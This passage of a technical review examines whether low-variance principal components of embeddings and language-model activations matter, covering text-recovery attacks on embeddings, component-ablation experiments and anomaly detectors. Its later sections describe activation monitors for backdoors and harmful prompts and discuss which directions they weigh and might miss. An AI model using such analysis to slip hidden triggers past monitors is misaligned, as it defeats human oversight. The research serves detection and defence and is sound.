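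If only one sentence in 50 were negated, the share would fall to about 0.25 per cent. If negation moved each sentence in a different direction, its effect would be spread over many components. The model might also barely encode some kinds of negation. All of these cases can produce the same high cosine similarity, so failure on negated pairs doesn't show where, or whether, the embedding stores negation.

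A direct test would embed many such pairs, subtract one vector from the other in each pair, and measure how much of the squared difference falls in each range of components. It would then train separate probes for negation on the top, middle and bottom ranges, and test them on new sentences and topics. Raunak and colleagues took this second step for syntax and sentiment, but not for negation, numbers or swapped roles. Their method could not have detected swapped roles, because it averages static word vectors, and the average is the same for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Testing for swapped roles requires an encoder that takes word order into account.

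### Recovering text from embeddings

Embeddings can hold details as fine as these, because researchers have reconstructed whole sentences from them. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to generate a text from an embedding, then embed that text, compare the result with the original embedding and revise the text, up to 50 times. The model exactly recovered 92 per cent of texts that were 32 tokens (words or parts of words) long and embedded with GTR-base, a retrieval model. It also recovered 89 per cent of patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Longer texts were harder to recover, and only 8 per cent of reconstructions were exact for texts averaging 81 tokens and embedded with an OpenAI model.

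Morris and colleagues also tested adding random noise to every coordinate as a defence. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced average retrieval performance by only 2 per cent, but it cut the BLEU score of the reconstructed texts to 13 per cent of its original value. Perhaps the large components, which resist noise, carry the gist of a text, and the small ones, which noise disrupts more easily, carry its exact wording.

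The noise affects small components more in relative terms because it has the same variance, here 0.0001, in every direction. If embeddings have length one, their total variance is at most 1. If the total is near 1, a component with 1.25 per cent of it would have about 125 times the variance of the noise, and one with 0.048 per cent, the average for components 301 to 400 in *CART*, would have about five times. Only components with less than 0.01 per cent would have more noise than signal.

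But all the other components also become less precise, and exact reconstruction needs more precision than retrieval. Retrieval succeeds if the right document is still among the nearest, whereas a single wrong word can make an exact reconstruction fail. So wording could be harder to recover than topic even if it lay entirely in the large components.

The reconstruction model may also have failed simply because it had learned only from clean embeddings. Newer work supports this explanation. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a different method that performed as well with noise of 0.01 as without it, and it succeeded as long as the noisy embeddings still worked for retrieval. Its reconstructions aim to preserve meaning more than exact wording, so this does not prove that every detail survived. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) trains its model to handle noise. Its reconstructions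 from noisy embeddings had a token overlap with the original text of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 for a baseline. Much of the wording was therefore still present in the noisy embeddings, even though the earlier method could not extract it.

To test whether wording depends on low-variance directions, an experimenter would have to change only those directions. They could remove the smallest components, train a new reconstruction model on the truncated embeddings, and compare it with one trained after removing the same amount of variance from larger components. If names and numbers disappeared from the first model's reconstructions but not the second's, the embedding would probably store them in the small components.

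## Removing small directions inside language models

A probe can show that a component carries information about a text, but not that anything uses it. Researchers can test more directly whether a language model uses a direction by removing it from the model's internal vectors, letting the model finish its computation, and measuring how much its predictions change.

### How a hidden state becomes a prediction

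A language model predicts the next token from the ones before it. It first computes a vector called the final hidden state, which usually has a few hundred to a few thousand coordinates. The unembedding matrix has one output vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the inner product of the hidden state and a token's output vector is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

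Xu tested which directions of the final hidden state matter most for the prediction. Xu first centred the unembedding by subtracting the average output vector from each token's output vector. This shifts all the logits equally, so the prediction doesn't change. The singular directions of the centred matrix are the principal components of the output vectors, and each squared singular value is proportional to the variance along its direction. The output vectors therefore differ little along a small singular direction. Every token counts equally in this calculation, whether it is "the" or a fragment the model almost never predicts.

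### Logit distance and prediction change

Xu measures the effect of changing the hidden state in two ways. The logit distance, D, is the sum of the squared changes in the centred logits. The prediction change, K, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions. It is the average amount by which log probability falls for tokens drawn from the old prediction. For small changes, K is close to

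F = ½ Σ p_t (δ_t − δ̄)²

where p_t is the probability of token t, δ_t is the change in its logit, and δ̄ is the average change weighted by probability. D gives all tokens equal weight, while F gives almost all the weight to the few plausible ones.

In Xu's example, the text is "She poured the milk into the" and the model splits its prediction evenly between "cup" and "glass". Three changes then have practically the same logit distance but different effects:

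| Change to the logits | D | F |
|---|---|---|
| Raise "cup" by ε and lower "glass" by ε | 2ε² | ε²/2 |
| Raise both by ε | about 2ε² | 0 |
| Raise one improbable token by ε and lower another by ε | 2ε² | about 0 |

With ε = 0.5, the change in the first row moves the probabilities from 50–50 to 73–27. The changes in the other two rows don't affect the choice between "cup" and "glass". The outcome depends on a small difference, as it does in Jolliffe's cloud-base regression.

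### Replacing the bottom 5 per cent

Xu ran the experiment on ten open-weight base models, which were not further trained to follow instructions. Seven were Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The others were Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. For each model, Xu sorted the singular directions by singular value and divided them into twenty equal bands. The bottom band holds the 5 per cent with the smallest values, or 205 of 4,096 directions in Llama-3.1-8B.

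Xu ran the models on 1,024 web documents of 128 tokens each. In each final hidden state, Xu replaced the part in the bottom band with its average over 512 other documents, which removed whatever distinguished the document along those directions. As a control, Xu made the same replacement in eight random subspaces with the same number of directions and rescaled each random change to the length of the bottom-band change. In eight of the models, the squared length of the bottom-band change was 2.8 to 5.6 times that of the unscaled random changes, so without rescaling, the bottom band could have had a larger effect simply because the change was bigger.

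The bottom-band changes moved the logits only 0.09 to 0.29 times as far as random changes of equal length. Yet in every model they changed the predictions several times as much, and they also raised the loss (the negative log probability of the token that came next) several times as much. The most probable token changed in 25 to 48 per cent of documents, depending on the model, compared with 10 to 29 per cent under the random changes. The main pattern also appeared on program code, with shorter contexts and in two instruction-tuned models. There was one exception among 56 combinations of model and condition.

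The effect is uneven across documents. The total prediction change was larger than under the control in only 47 to 68 per cent of documents, and the median document's loss was about the same as under the control. The tenth of documents with the largest excess loss accounted for 63 to 115 per cent of the total excess. The share can exceed 100 per cent because the other documents, taken together, had lower loss than under the control. Someone who looked at only a few typical documents could easily conclude that the bottom band was unimportant.

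Xu traced the effect to the two most probable tokens in each document. If the difference between their output vectors pointed in a random direction, 5 per cent of its squared length would be expected to lie in the bottom band. The actual share was several times larger, and the excess loss appeared mainly in documents where the share was high. Much of the increase comes from how common the tokens are. Pairs drawn according to how often the model predicts them had a share 7.2 to 10.8 times that of pairs drawn evenly from the vocabulary. The share for the two most probable tokens in a particular document was 1.29 to 1.59 times that of the pairs drawn by prediction frequency.

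This resembles the rare-class problem. Most predictions depend on the differences among commonly predicted tokens, but these tokens are a small part of the vocabulary, so their differences add little to a variance that weights every token equally.

### Choosing directions by their effect

The bottom band has low variance in the output vectors, but not necessarily in the hidden states. Near the end of the model, it accounted for between 1.5 and 6.6 times its proportional share of the hidden states' variance, so PCA fitted on those states would not necessarily rank its directions last. Xu's main result is therefore evidence against judging a direction by its variance in the output vectors alone. It does not establish the broader claim that small principal components of activations matter.

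A truncation test supports this reading. Xu removed 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the directions, again replacing them with their averages. At every level, removing the directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than removing random ones. At 20 per cent, the difference was 0.11 to 1.24 nats. (When the loss rises by one nat, the probability of the correct token typically falls by a factor of 2.7.) Xu then ranked the same directions by their expected effect on the prediction, measured on the 512 sample documents. Removing the lowest-ranked 20 per cent raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than removing a random 20 per cent.

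Another method chose the directions that minimized the average squared error in the logits on the sample documents, which amounts to PCA truncation of the logits. At 20 per cent, it raised the loss even less than the ranking by predicted effect did in nine of the ten models. A method based on variance can therefore work well here if it uses the variation that occurs when the model reads text.

Removing the top 5 per cent of singular directions raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom 5 per cent in nine of the ten models. Removing the top directions raises the loss because it moves the logits a long way. Removing the bottom directions moves the logits only a short way, but raises the loss a lot relative to that distance.

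Xu cites two earlier studies that found such removals fairly harmless. Joshi and colleagues (2025) removed the smallest 5 to 15 per cent of singular values and found task accuracy largely unchanged. Hu and colleagues (2026) reported that the top-ranked tokens mostly kept their places after their removal. When Xu repeated Hu and colleagues' removal in Llama-3.1-8B, the original top token stayed first in 47 per cent of documents, compared with 68 per cent after random removals of equal length. The studies used different prompts and scoring, and accuracy can stay the same while many individual predictions change.

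The result applies to embedding search only by analogy, but the mathematics is similar. A search engine that uses inner products multiplies a query vector by a matrix of document vectors, just as a language model multiplies its hidden state by the unembedding. If the top documents differ mainly along directions in which the collection as a whole varies little, dropping those directions would reorder the top results while barely changing the average score. Xu did not test this, and the retrieval results of Takeshita and colleagues suggest that the effect is usually weaker in search. A search engine also has no softmax that concentrates the outcome on one or two candidates, although looking only at the first result has a similar effect.

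### Small directions with a job of their own

Xu credits an earlier observation to Cancedda (2024). In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda removed almost the same 5 per cent of directions from three LLaMA-2 models. Removing them after the final layers raised the loss more than removing a random subspace of the same size. Xu's controls match the lengths of the changes, which Cancedda's comparison did not.

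Cancedda's main finding concerns earlier layers, where the removal did far more damage. The explanation involves attention, which a model uses to copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens so far. When a head has nothing useful to copy, it can put most of its attention on the special token that begins every text, called an "attention sink". In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early layer marks this token as a sink by writing a very long vector there, almost entirely within the bottom 5 per cent of directions. The unembedding amplifies those directions so little that what the heads copy from the sink has little effect on the choice of the next word.

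Two further tests suggest that the sudden improvement depends on the first token. In one, Cancedda swapped the contents of the removed directions between texts, position by position. This left the first token unchanged because its vector is the same in every text, and restoring the last 5 per cent of directions no longer brought a sudden improvement. In the other, Cancedda removed directions from the first token alone, and the sudden improvement returned. The directions just above the bottom 5 per cent were much less important. Removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12, while keeping the bottom 5 per cent, raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

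The small directions here hold the sink vector, and LLaMA-2 does not work properly without it. The vector is the same for every text, so a probe could not recover anything about a text from it. It is therefore neither noise nor meaning in the usual sense. A sentence embedding has no later attention layers that could depend on such a vector, so the damage inside LLaMA-2 is not a reason to expect similar harm from truncating a finished embedding.

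### How a few very large activations inflate PC1

Long vectors at particular tokens also distort PCA of a model's activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found extremely large values in a few fixed coordinates (only two in LLaMA-2 13B) at particular tokens, such as the first word. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) calls activations massive when the largest value is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. It also finds that setting these values to zero severely damages a model, while replacing them with their averages does little harm. Their size matters to the computation but hardly depends on the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) similarly finds that the affected token's hidden state points in nearly the same direction whatever the input.

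A rare vector of this kind can account for most of the variance. Suppose one token in 100 lies 50 times as far from the mean of the others as an ordinary token. If a fraction p of the tokens is separated from the rest by a gap δ, the gap adds p(1 − p)|δ|² to the variance. Here that is 0.0099 × 2,500, or about 25 times the total variance among ordinary tokens. A single direction then holds about 96 per cent of the variance, although it only distinguishes one token in 100 from the rest.

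GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, is close to this example. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that PC1 held 96.66 per cent of the variance of its activations when the sample included every token, but only 3.89 per cent when the first position in each text was left out. Leaving out the first position made much less difference in Pythia-160M, where PC1's share fell only from 92.41 to 88.16 per cent. A few tokens can also distort any measure built on squared error. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) notes that fewer than one token in a thousand could otherwise dominate its measure of how well a method reconstructs activations.

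This affects how to read the figures in *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026). Salfati projected the activations in blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2 onto their largest principal components and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 47 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens. The last column of the table comes from a separate calculation that assumes very large activations account for 90 per cent of the total variance and the first component captures all of that 90 per cent.

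| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity | Share of the other variance, if very large activations hold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 50% |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 90% |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 99% |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 | 100% |

The paper doesn't discuss very large activations, but they could explain much of why eight components keep 95 per cent of the variance yet give a perplexity of 3,441. Under the assumption in the last column, those eight would keep only half of the variation among ordinary tokens, so severe damage would be unsurprising. The result for 256 components is harder to explain this way, because perplexity is still three times as high as with all 768, even if the 256 keep 99 per cent of the ordinary variation.

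These results warrant caution because most of the experiments used only 16 evaluation samples, all from one collection of Wikipedia text, and the paper has no control that removes the same amount of variance from larger components. Salfati also works for fraQtl AI Research, a compression company, and argues in a companion paper for storing all directions at lower precision instead of dropping some. Errors may also build up because each block of the model works on the previous block's output. Truncating a sentence embedding once, after the last layer, avoids that problem.

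Salfati's explanation is also incomplete. Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to changes along it. Adding small amounts of noise along each component showed about the same average sensitivity in all 768 directions, and Salfati concludes that importance is spread broadly across them. But if sensitivity is uniform, this product is exactly as concentrated as the variance. Ranking directions by it would then favor the highest-variance components, which are the ones PCA keeps.

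BERT and E5 embeddings also have one dominant component, so their explained variance can be misleading in the same way, although the component may have a different cause.

### Simplified models that fail on new data

A truncated model may match the original well on the kind of data used to fit the components but differ from it on other kinds of data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this with small language models trained on sequences of brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. To predict the right closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket, which may be far back in the sequence.

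The models do this with attention. They compute a query vector and a key vector for each token, which attends most to earlier tokens whose keys have a large inner product with its query. Friedman and colleagues collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences, applied singular value decomposition, and kept only the directions with the largest singular values. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On patterns that had not occurred in training, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often made different predictions. With eight directions, the simplified model also failed on some sequences nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly.

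The large directions captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which were enough for most familiar sequences. The original model used finer distinctions on new sequences, and these were partly encoded in the directions that truncation had removed.

Larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code showed a similar gap. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, among cases the original model got right. Predictions stayed the same more often in Java than in JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head to 16 directions left 75 per cent of these predictions unchanged in Java but as few as 61 per cent in an unseen language. There was no clear gap for Java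 code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

Simplification does not always make a model generalize worse. When Friedman and colleagues forced each token to attend only to its best match, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets. They based this rule on the structure of the task, not on a sample of activations.

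The team offers two explanations for the gaps. The training sequences may not vary along the directions that matter for new sequences, in which case fitting the components on more varied data should help. Alternatively, the sample may contain the relevant features, but with too little variance for PCA to rank them highly. The first problem can also affect sentence embeddings, and may explain why Contriever did so badly at retrieval after Takeshita and colleagues fitted PCA on everyday sentences. Testing on held-out texts from the original collection would not reveal such a loss.

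### Equally necessary features with unequal variance

The second explanation raises the question of why a network would give an important feature little variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied this in networks trained on tasks they fully controlled. In the simplest experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two independent facts about them. The easy fact was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The network learned to report both perfectly, including on new examples.

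The two features were equally necessary for the task, but *Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy one accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in the network's last internal layer and the hard one for around 5 per cent. This variance grows with the square of the distance between the class means, so a tenfold difference implies that the hard feature's classes were about a third as far apart as the easy feature's.

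When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components of one such network, it still classified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. To check that the network used the directions they had found, they added or subtracted the difference between the hard feature's two class means. This reversed the network's output for the hard feature without changing its output for the easy one, unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the hard feature's output took a smaller change than reversing the easy feature's, as the shorter distance between its class means would suggest.

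Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. The network normally learns the easy feature first, and training it on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. The network can also represent a hard feature in several forms that are not linear transformations of one another, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained on the hard feature first and also counted all these forms, the imbalance disappeared.

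Features present in 10 per cent of examples had less variance than those present in half. The team links this to rare features being learned later. However, some of the difference follows from frequency alone. If the distance between the class means is the same, a feature's variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of examples that contain it. This value falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so the rarer feature would have only 36 per cent as much variance.

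Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to answer several questions about English sentences generated from an artificial grammar. Near the output, the identity of a noun took up much more variance than whether it was singular or plural. The number of possible answers seems to matter, since there are many nouns but each is either singular or plural. If sentence encoders behave the same way, topic, which has many possible values, would take up more variance than a yes-or-no property such as negation, even if the encoder represented both reliably.

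That remains a conjecture, because these were small networks trained to give explicit answers, while sentence encoders usually learn to place related texts close together. The pattern also has exceptions. In some image networks, shape took up more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. The hard feature also had slightly more variance than the easy one when networks were trained with one common method and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training.

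Variance is still relevant. Lampinen and colleagues point out that many components in their networks are noise. The network with two yes-or-no outputs can use at most two directions of its last internal layer, so the other directions in that layer don't affect its answers. Ignoring variance and treating all components as equally important would therefore introduce a different bias.

Interventions can show which directions the network uses, but researchers have to choose which ones to test, and Lampinen and colleagues warn that they often choose with PCA or similar methods. An experiment can then confirm that a large component affects the output without testing a smaller one that also does. The omission would be easy to notice in the two-feature network, because changing the easy feature leaves half of the answers unexplained, but a sentence encoder has no such list of answers to check against.

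## Detecting harmful and anomalous text with and without the small components

If networks rely on features that account for little variance, truncating embeddings could remove information that is important for filtering harmful text. Vaičiukynas and colleagues tested this for hate speech by running the same detectors on full embeddings and on embeddings reduced to 64 principal components.

### Hate speech with all dimensions and with 64 components

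The comments came from collections in three languages. The Lithuanian one has 12,054 comments, 54 per cent of them hateful. The Russian one has 163,187 and the English one 360,493, with 19 and 27 per cent toxic or hateful. For each of the six encoders, Vaičiukynas and colleagues trained two kinds of detector. CatBoost is a supervised method that combines up to 500 small decision trees and learns from both hateful and neutral comments. HBOS is a one-class method that learns from hateful comments alone. It scores how unusual a new comment would be among them, so neutral comments should stand out. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the six encoders:

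| Language | Supervised, all dimensions | Supervised, 64 components | One-class, all dimensions | One-class, 64 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 0.861 | 0.850 | 0.603 | 0.580 |
| Russian | 0.964 | 0.961 | 0.821 | 0.743 |
| English | 0.831 | 0.830 | 0.664 | 0.568 |

PCA hardly affected supervised detection. AUROC fell by at most 0.012 and rose slightly in three of the 18 cases. With the encoder e5 on Russian comments, it went from 0.978 to 0.975. One-class detection got worse in all 18 cases, by up to 0.121. There, e5's AUROC fell from 0.890 to 0.831 on Russian, and gemma's fell from 0.731 to 0.613 on English.

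Supervised scores fell most in Lithuanian, by about 0.01 for every encoder. This is a little surprising if the discarded components were mostly noise, because removing noise should help most when labelled examples are scarce, and Lithuanian had by far the fewest. But the collections also differ in topic and in how people labelled them, so this is only weak evidence that the discarded components held usable information about hate.

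### Rotation and truncation

The one-class results can't establish that the small components contain subtle signs of hate speech that a supervised detector can do without. PCA rotates the embeddings onto new axes and then drops most of those axes. HBOS is sensitive to both changes, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

HBOS builds a separate histogram for each coordinate. A comment gets a high outlier score if its coordinates fall where the histograms are nearly empty. When the histograms are bell-shaped, this amounts to dividing each coordinate's squared deviation from the mean by its variance and summing the results. The method ignores correlations between coordinates, so its scores depend on the choice of axes.

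The covariance matrix of the four invented texts shows how much this can matter. Both coordinates had a variance of 10, while PC1 had 18 and PC2 had 2. Suppose that hateful comments have this covariance, and that two new comments each lie 4 units from their mean:

| | Original coordinates | Both components | PC1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 4 units away along PC1 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Comment 4 units away along PC2 | 1.6 | 8 | 0 |
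| Average hateful comment | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Neither new comment looks unusual in the original coordinates. Rotation alone makes the one along PC2 stand out clearly and the one along PC1 look even more ordinary. Truncation then hides the comment along PC2 completely.

If the original coordinates have similar variances, HBOS on the full embedding behaves much like Euclidean distance from the mean. On principal components, it behaves more like Mahalanobis distance, which divides by each component's variance. The study therefore effectively changes the distance measure as well as reducing the full embedding to 64 components. If neutral comments differ from hateful ones mainly along the largest components, the change in distance alone could lower the AUROC.

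Two runs that the study does not report would separate the effects of rotation and truncation. One would apply HBOS to all the components after rotation. The other would truncate to 64 components and then rotate the result back to the original coordinates, so that only the truncation differed from the baseline. Vaičiukynas and colleagues suggest that histogram-based scoring depends more on fine-grained density information than decision trees do. They may be right, but rotation would also explain the results.

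The supervised results have a milder version of the problem, because each split in a decision tree also uses one coordinate at a time. Rotation may help CatBoost by gathering useful information into fewer coordinates, which could hide part of a loss from truncation. The cause matters less for choosing a detector, since adding PCA made this one-class method worse every time and did little harm to the supervised one.

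### Rhetorical questions and a weak test

Yao and colleagues also compared 64 components with the full space, in a study of how language models represent rhetorical questions. They used 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit, which annotators labelled as rhetorical or as genuine requests for information. The activations came mainly from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Keeping only 64 components changed the AUROC of a difference-of-means probe by less than one point out of 100 in every model and layer.

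However, this probe is a poor test of low-variance directions. It scores each text by its position along the line between the two class means, so each component's weight is the gap between the means along that component. A component with a small gap gets a small weight even if the classes hardly overlap along it.

Suppose that one component has a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 within each class, so its separation is d = 1. Another has a gap of only 0.2, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so d = 4. The difference-of-means probe gives the first component ten times the weight of the second. On both together, it has a separation of (2² + 0.2²)/√(2²·2² + 0.2²·0.05²), or about 1.01. The best linear probe divides each gap by the variance before weighting, and reaches √(1² + 4²), or 4.12:

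| Probe | AUROC with both components | AUROC with the large one only |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.762 | 0.760 |
| Best linear probe | 0.998 | 0.760 |

The difference-of-means probe reportedly loses less than one point when the small components are dropped, although they held most of the information. We would expect this if those components were useless, but also if they were useful in a way this probe could not exploit.

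Yao and colleagues trained two probes that can exploit such directions, logistic regression and a support vector machine, but only on the 64 components. They argue that the rest would add little because even the 64th component explains well under 1 per cent of the variance. But the remaining components could together explain much of the variance. If 4,000 of them averaged 0.01 per cent each, they would account for 40 per cent. A component's share of the variance also doesn't determine how well it separates two classes.

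The study also gives a reason not to judge truncation by AUROC alone. On Reddit questions, the trained probes and the difference-of-means probe had similar AUROCs but ranked the questions differently. The 20 per cent that each probe rated most rhetorical had an overlap of around 0.25 (the number of questions in both groups divided by the number in either). With 484 test questions, only about 39 of each probe's top 97 were the same. Truncation could likewise leave a detector's AUROC unchanged but alter which texts it flags, which would matter to anyone relying on it to catch a particular kind of text.

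Models also don't seem to represent rhetorical questions along a single direction. Probes trained on one dataset reached an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other, although the cosine similarity between the two datasets' probe directions was typically only 0.2 to 0.4. If several directions can each identify rhetorical questions reasonably well, losing some of them to truncation may do little harm, whereas a property that a model represents along only one direction would be lost along with that direction.

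### Anomalies in directions where normal data hardly vary

Some safety systems look for inputs that differ from anything in their training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Low-variance directions can be useful here because when normal inputs hardly vary along a direction, even a small shift along it is suspicious.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested this with an image classifier. The network had learned to sort photographs into ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and its last internal layer had 512 coordinates. They applied PCA to that layer and trained a new classifier on different ranges of components. They then used the same kinds of ranges to detect photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, by computing the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean from the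 chosen components only.

| Components used | Accuracy in classifying photographs | AUROC in detecting house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |
| 1 to 9 | 94.1% | 0.881 |
| 10 to 512 | 20.5% | 0.941 |

The first nine components classified as accurately as all 512, and the other 503 did only somewhat better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The small components detected the house numbers slightly better than the full set did, and clearly better than the first nine, although their classification accuracy alone would be good reason to call them noise. Euclidean distance, which gives small components little weight, scored 0.893.

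Nine components are probably enough for classification because the means of ten classes, measured from their common centre, span at most nine directions. Training a network only to tell the classes apart does little to make its embeddings vary in other directions. The remaining components are then nearly constant for normal photographs, but the training does not force them to stay constant for other kinds of image.

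The small components also have an advantage because there are 503 of them. Suppose an unusual image has scores with a standard deviation 20 per cent larger than normal along every component. The squared scores, divided by their normal variances, are then 44 per cent larger on average. Over nine components, the total averages 9 for a normal image, with a standard deviation of 4.2, and 13 for an unusual one, so the two distributions overlap heavily. Over 503 components, the normal total averages 503, with a standard deviation of 32, and the unusual total averages 724. If the components vary independently, this difference separates the two kinds of image almost perfectly. The small components may therefore do better because many slightly informative components are better than a few, rather than because each is more informative than a large one. A comparison with other groups of nine components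 would help distinguish these explanations.

In the statistical example, Mahalanobis distance did poorly on the rare class, whose texts differed from ordinary ones along only one direction. It does well when anomalous texts differ along many directions.

Further tests suggest that Mahalanobis distance captures information missing from a classifier's own confidence. ODIN, another detector, flags images for which the classifier gives no class a high probability. Kamoi and Kobayashi combined it with a version of Mahalanobis distance that ignores the classes. In one test, on a kind of anomaly they had not tuned the detector for, ODIN alone had an AUROC of 0.682, the distance alone 0.741, and the two together 0.863. An improvement this large would be unlikely if both relied on the same information.

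*MaRS* (2026) measures the effect by component in medical images. It examines residual vectors, in which fewer than a third of the components hold over 90 per cent of the variance. For each component, it divides the average squared deviation of images from a different dataset by that of normal images. This ratio was 1.64 times as large among the low-variance components as among the high-variance ones. The normal images came from a separate test set. This matters because PCA tends to underestimate the smallest variances in the sample used to fit it, which could make any new image look anomalous along those components.

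### Unusual requests to a dialogue system

Mahalanobis distance also works well on text. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, studied systems that sort a user's request into one of a fixed list of intents, such as asking for the weather. Such a system should reject requests that fit none of them. The simplest approach is to reject a request when the classifier's highest probability is low. Podolskiy and colleagues compared this with the Mahalanobis distance from the request's embedding to the nearest class mean. With RoBERTa, a language model that they had trained further on the intents, the results were:

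| Dataset | AUROC, classifier confidence | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | Valid requests wrongly rejected, confidence | Valid requests wrongly rejected, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.971 | 0.984 | 11.6% | 6.8% |
| ROSTD | 0.993 | 0.998 | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| SNIPS | 0.953 | 0.976 | 25.5% | 12.3% |

The last two columns apply when the detector catches 95 per cent of the requests it should reject. False rejections fell by roughly half or more, which is a substantial practical gain, although the SNIPS figures varied a lot between runs.

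Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the success to the additional training, which packs requests with the same intent tightly together. The average cosine similarity between a valid request and its class mean was at least 0.95 on all three datasets. When requests with the same intent vary so little, a modest departure is large relative to their normal spread, so Mahalanobis distance detects it. Mahalanobis distance helped less reliably with an older type of network that did not use a pretrained language model. On SNIPS, that network's AUROC was 0.937 with classifier confidence and 0.871 with Mahalanobis distance.

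This fits what Kamoi and Kobayashi found for images, but it doesn't show that the low-variance components were responsible, because Mahalanobis distance and classifier confidence differ in more than the weight they give to small components. The embeddings were also trained on those intents, and a general-purpose sentence encoder may not cluster texts as tightly.

Some errors occur because a request can be close to normal ones in every direction and still be one the system should refuse. For example, the detector accepted a request to read out a friend's text message because the system had an intent for sending text messages. Harmful requests may often be this close to normal ones, since they can use the same words and topics.

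### Monitoring activations inside language models

Newer detectors apply similar ideas to a language model's activations. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor for backdoors and other misbehaviour. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. The monitor subtracts each layer's activation at the last token from the next layer's. It subtracts the usual mean from each coordinate of these differences and divides by the usual standard deviation. It then combines the results within each layer, and then across layers.

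The paper's reason for dividing is that the most revealing anomalies appear in low-variance dimensions, where clean inputs cause little variation but harmful ones cause large shifts. These dimensions are coordinates, not principal components. In the invented covariance matrix, both coordinates have a variance of 10, so this kind of scaling would not reveal that the data vary much less along PC2. The claim therefore supports the idea that low-variance parts of an activation can be useful for detection, but it doesn't show whether the smallest principal components are.

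*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) detects harmful prompts using the first principal component (PC1) of a language model's activations on safe prompts. It measures the angle between PC1 and the activation for a new prompt, but this angle also depends on the other components. If an activation has a part of length 10 along PC1 and a part of length 2 in all other directions combined, the angle is about 11 degrees. If the second part grows to 4, the angle grows to about 22 degrees, whichever components caused the growth. Good performance from this detector would therefore not show whether harmful intent lies in the largest component or in the small ones.

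### Anomalies in the large components

Anomalies can also appear along directions in which normal data vary widely. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) studies image artefacts, some of which are much harder to detect than others. The difference in difficulty was larger on average for methods that use a network's internal features. The paper's hypothesis is that differences in colour lie along high-variance directions. Mahalanobis distance gives these directions less weight, so it may miss an artefact that is anomalous mainly in its colour.

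*Latent Anomaly Knowledge Excavation* (2026) takes this view further in models that process both images and text. Its detector uses only the neurons that vary most across 64 normal samples. The paper argues that low-variance channels are "dormant, task-irrelevant noise", while high-variance ones represent what normal images look like, so anomalies disturb them most. Like the monitor for language models, the detector ranks individual coordinates by variance instead of principal components.

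These findings conflict less than they seem to, because small and large components help detect different kinds of anomaly. Mahalanobis distance measures a shift relative to the normal variation along each component, so small components are good at revealing changes that break a normally stable pattern. Large components matter more when the anomaly is a big change in something that already varies a lot, such as colour. Such a change can be hard to detect by any distance from normal data, because normal inputs vary in similar ways.

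A switch to an unusual topic might produce a large change along directions in which ordinary text already varies, while a hidden trigger might change the embedding along directions in which ordinary text barely varies. This is a guess, and the pattern may differ between models. Someone who doesn't know what the anomalies will look like has little reason to discard either the high-variance or the low-variance components.

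### Sycophancy and the part outside the PCA subspace

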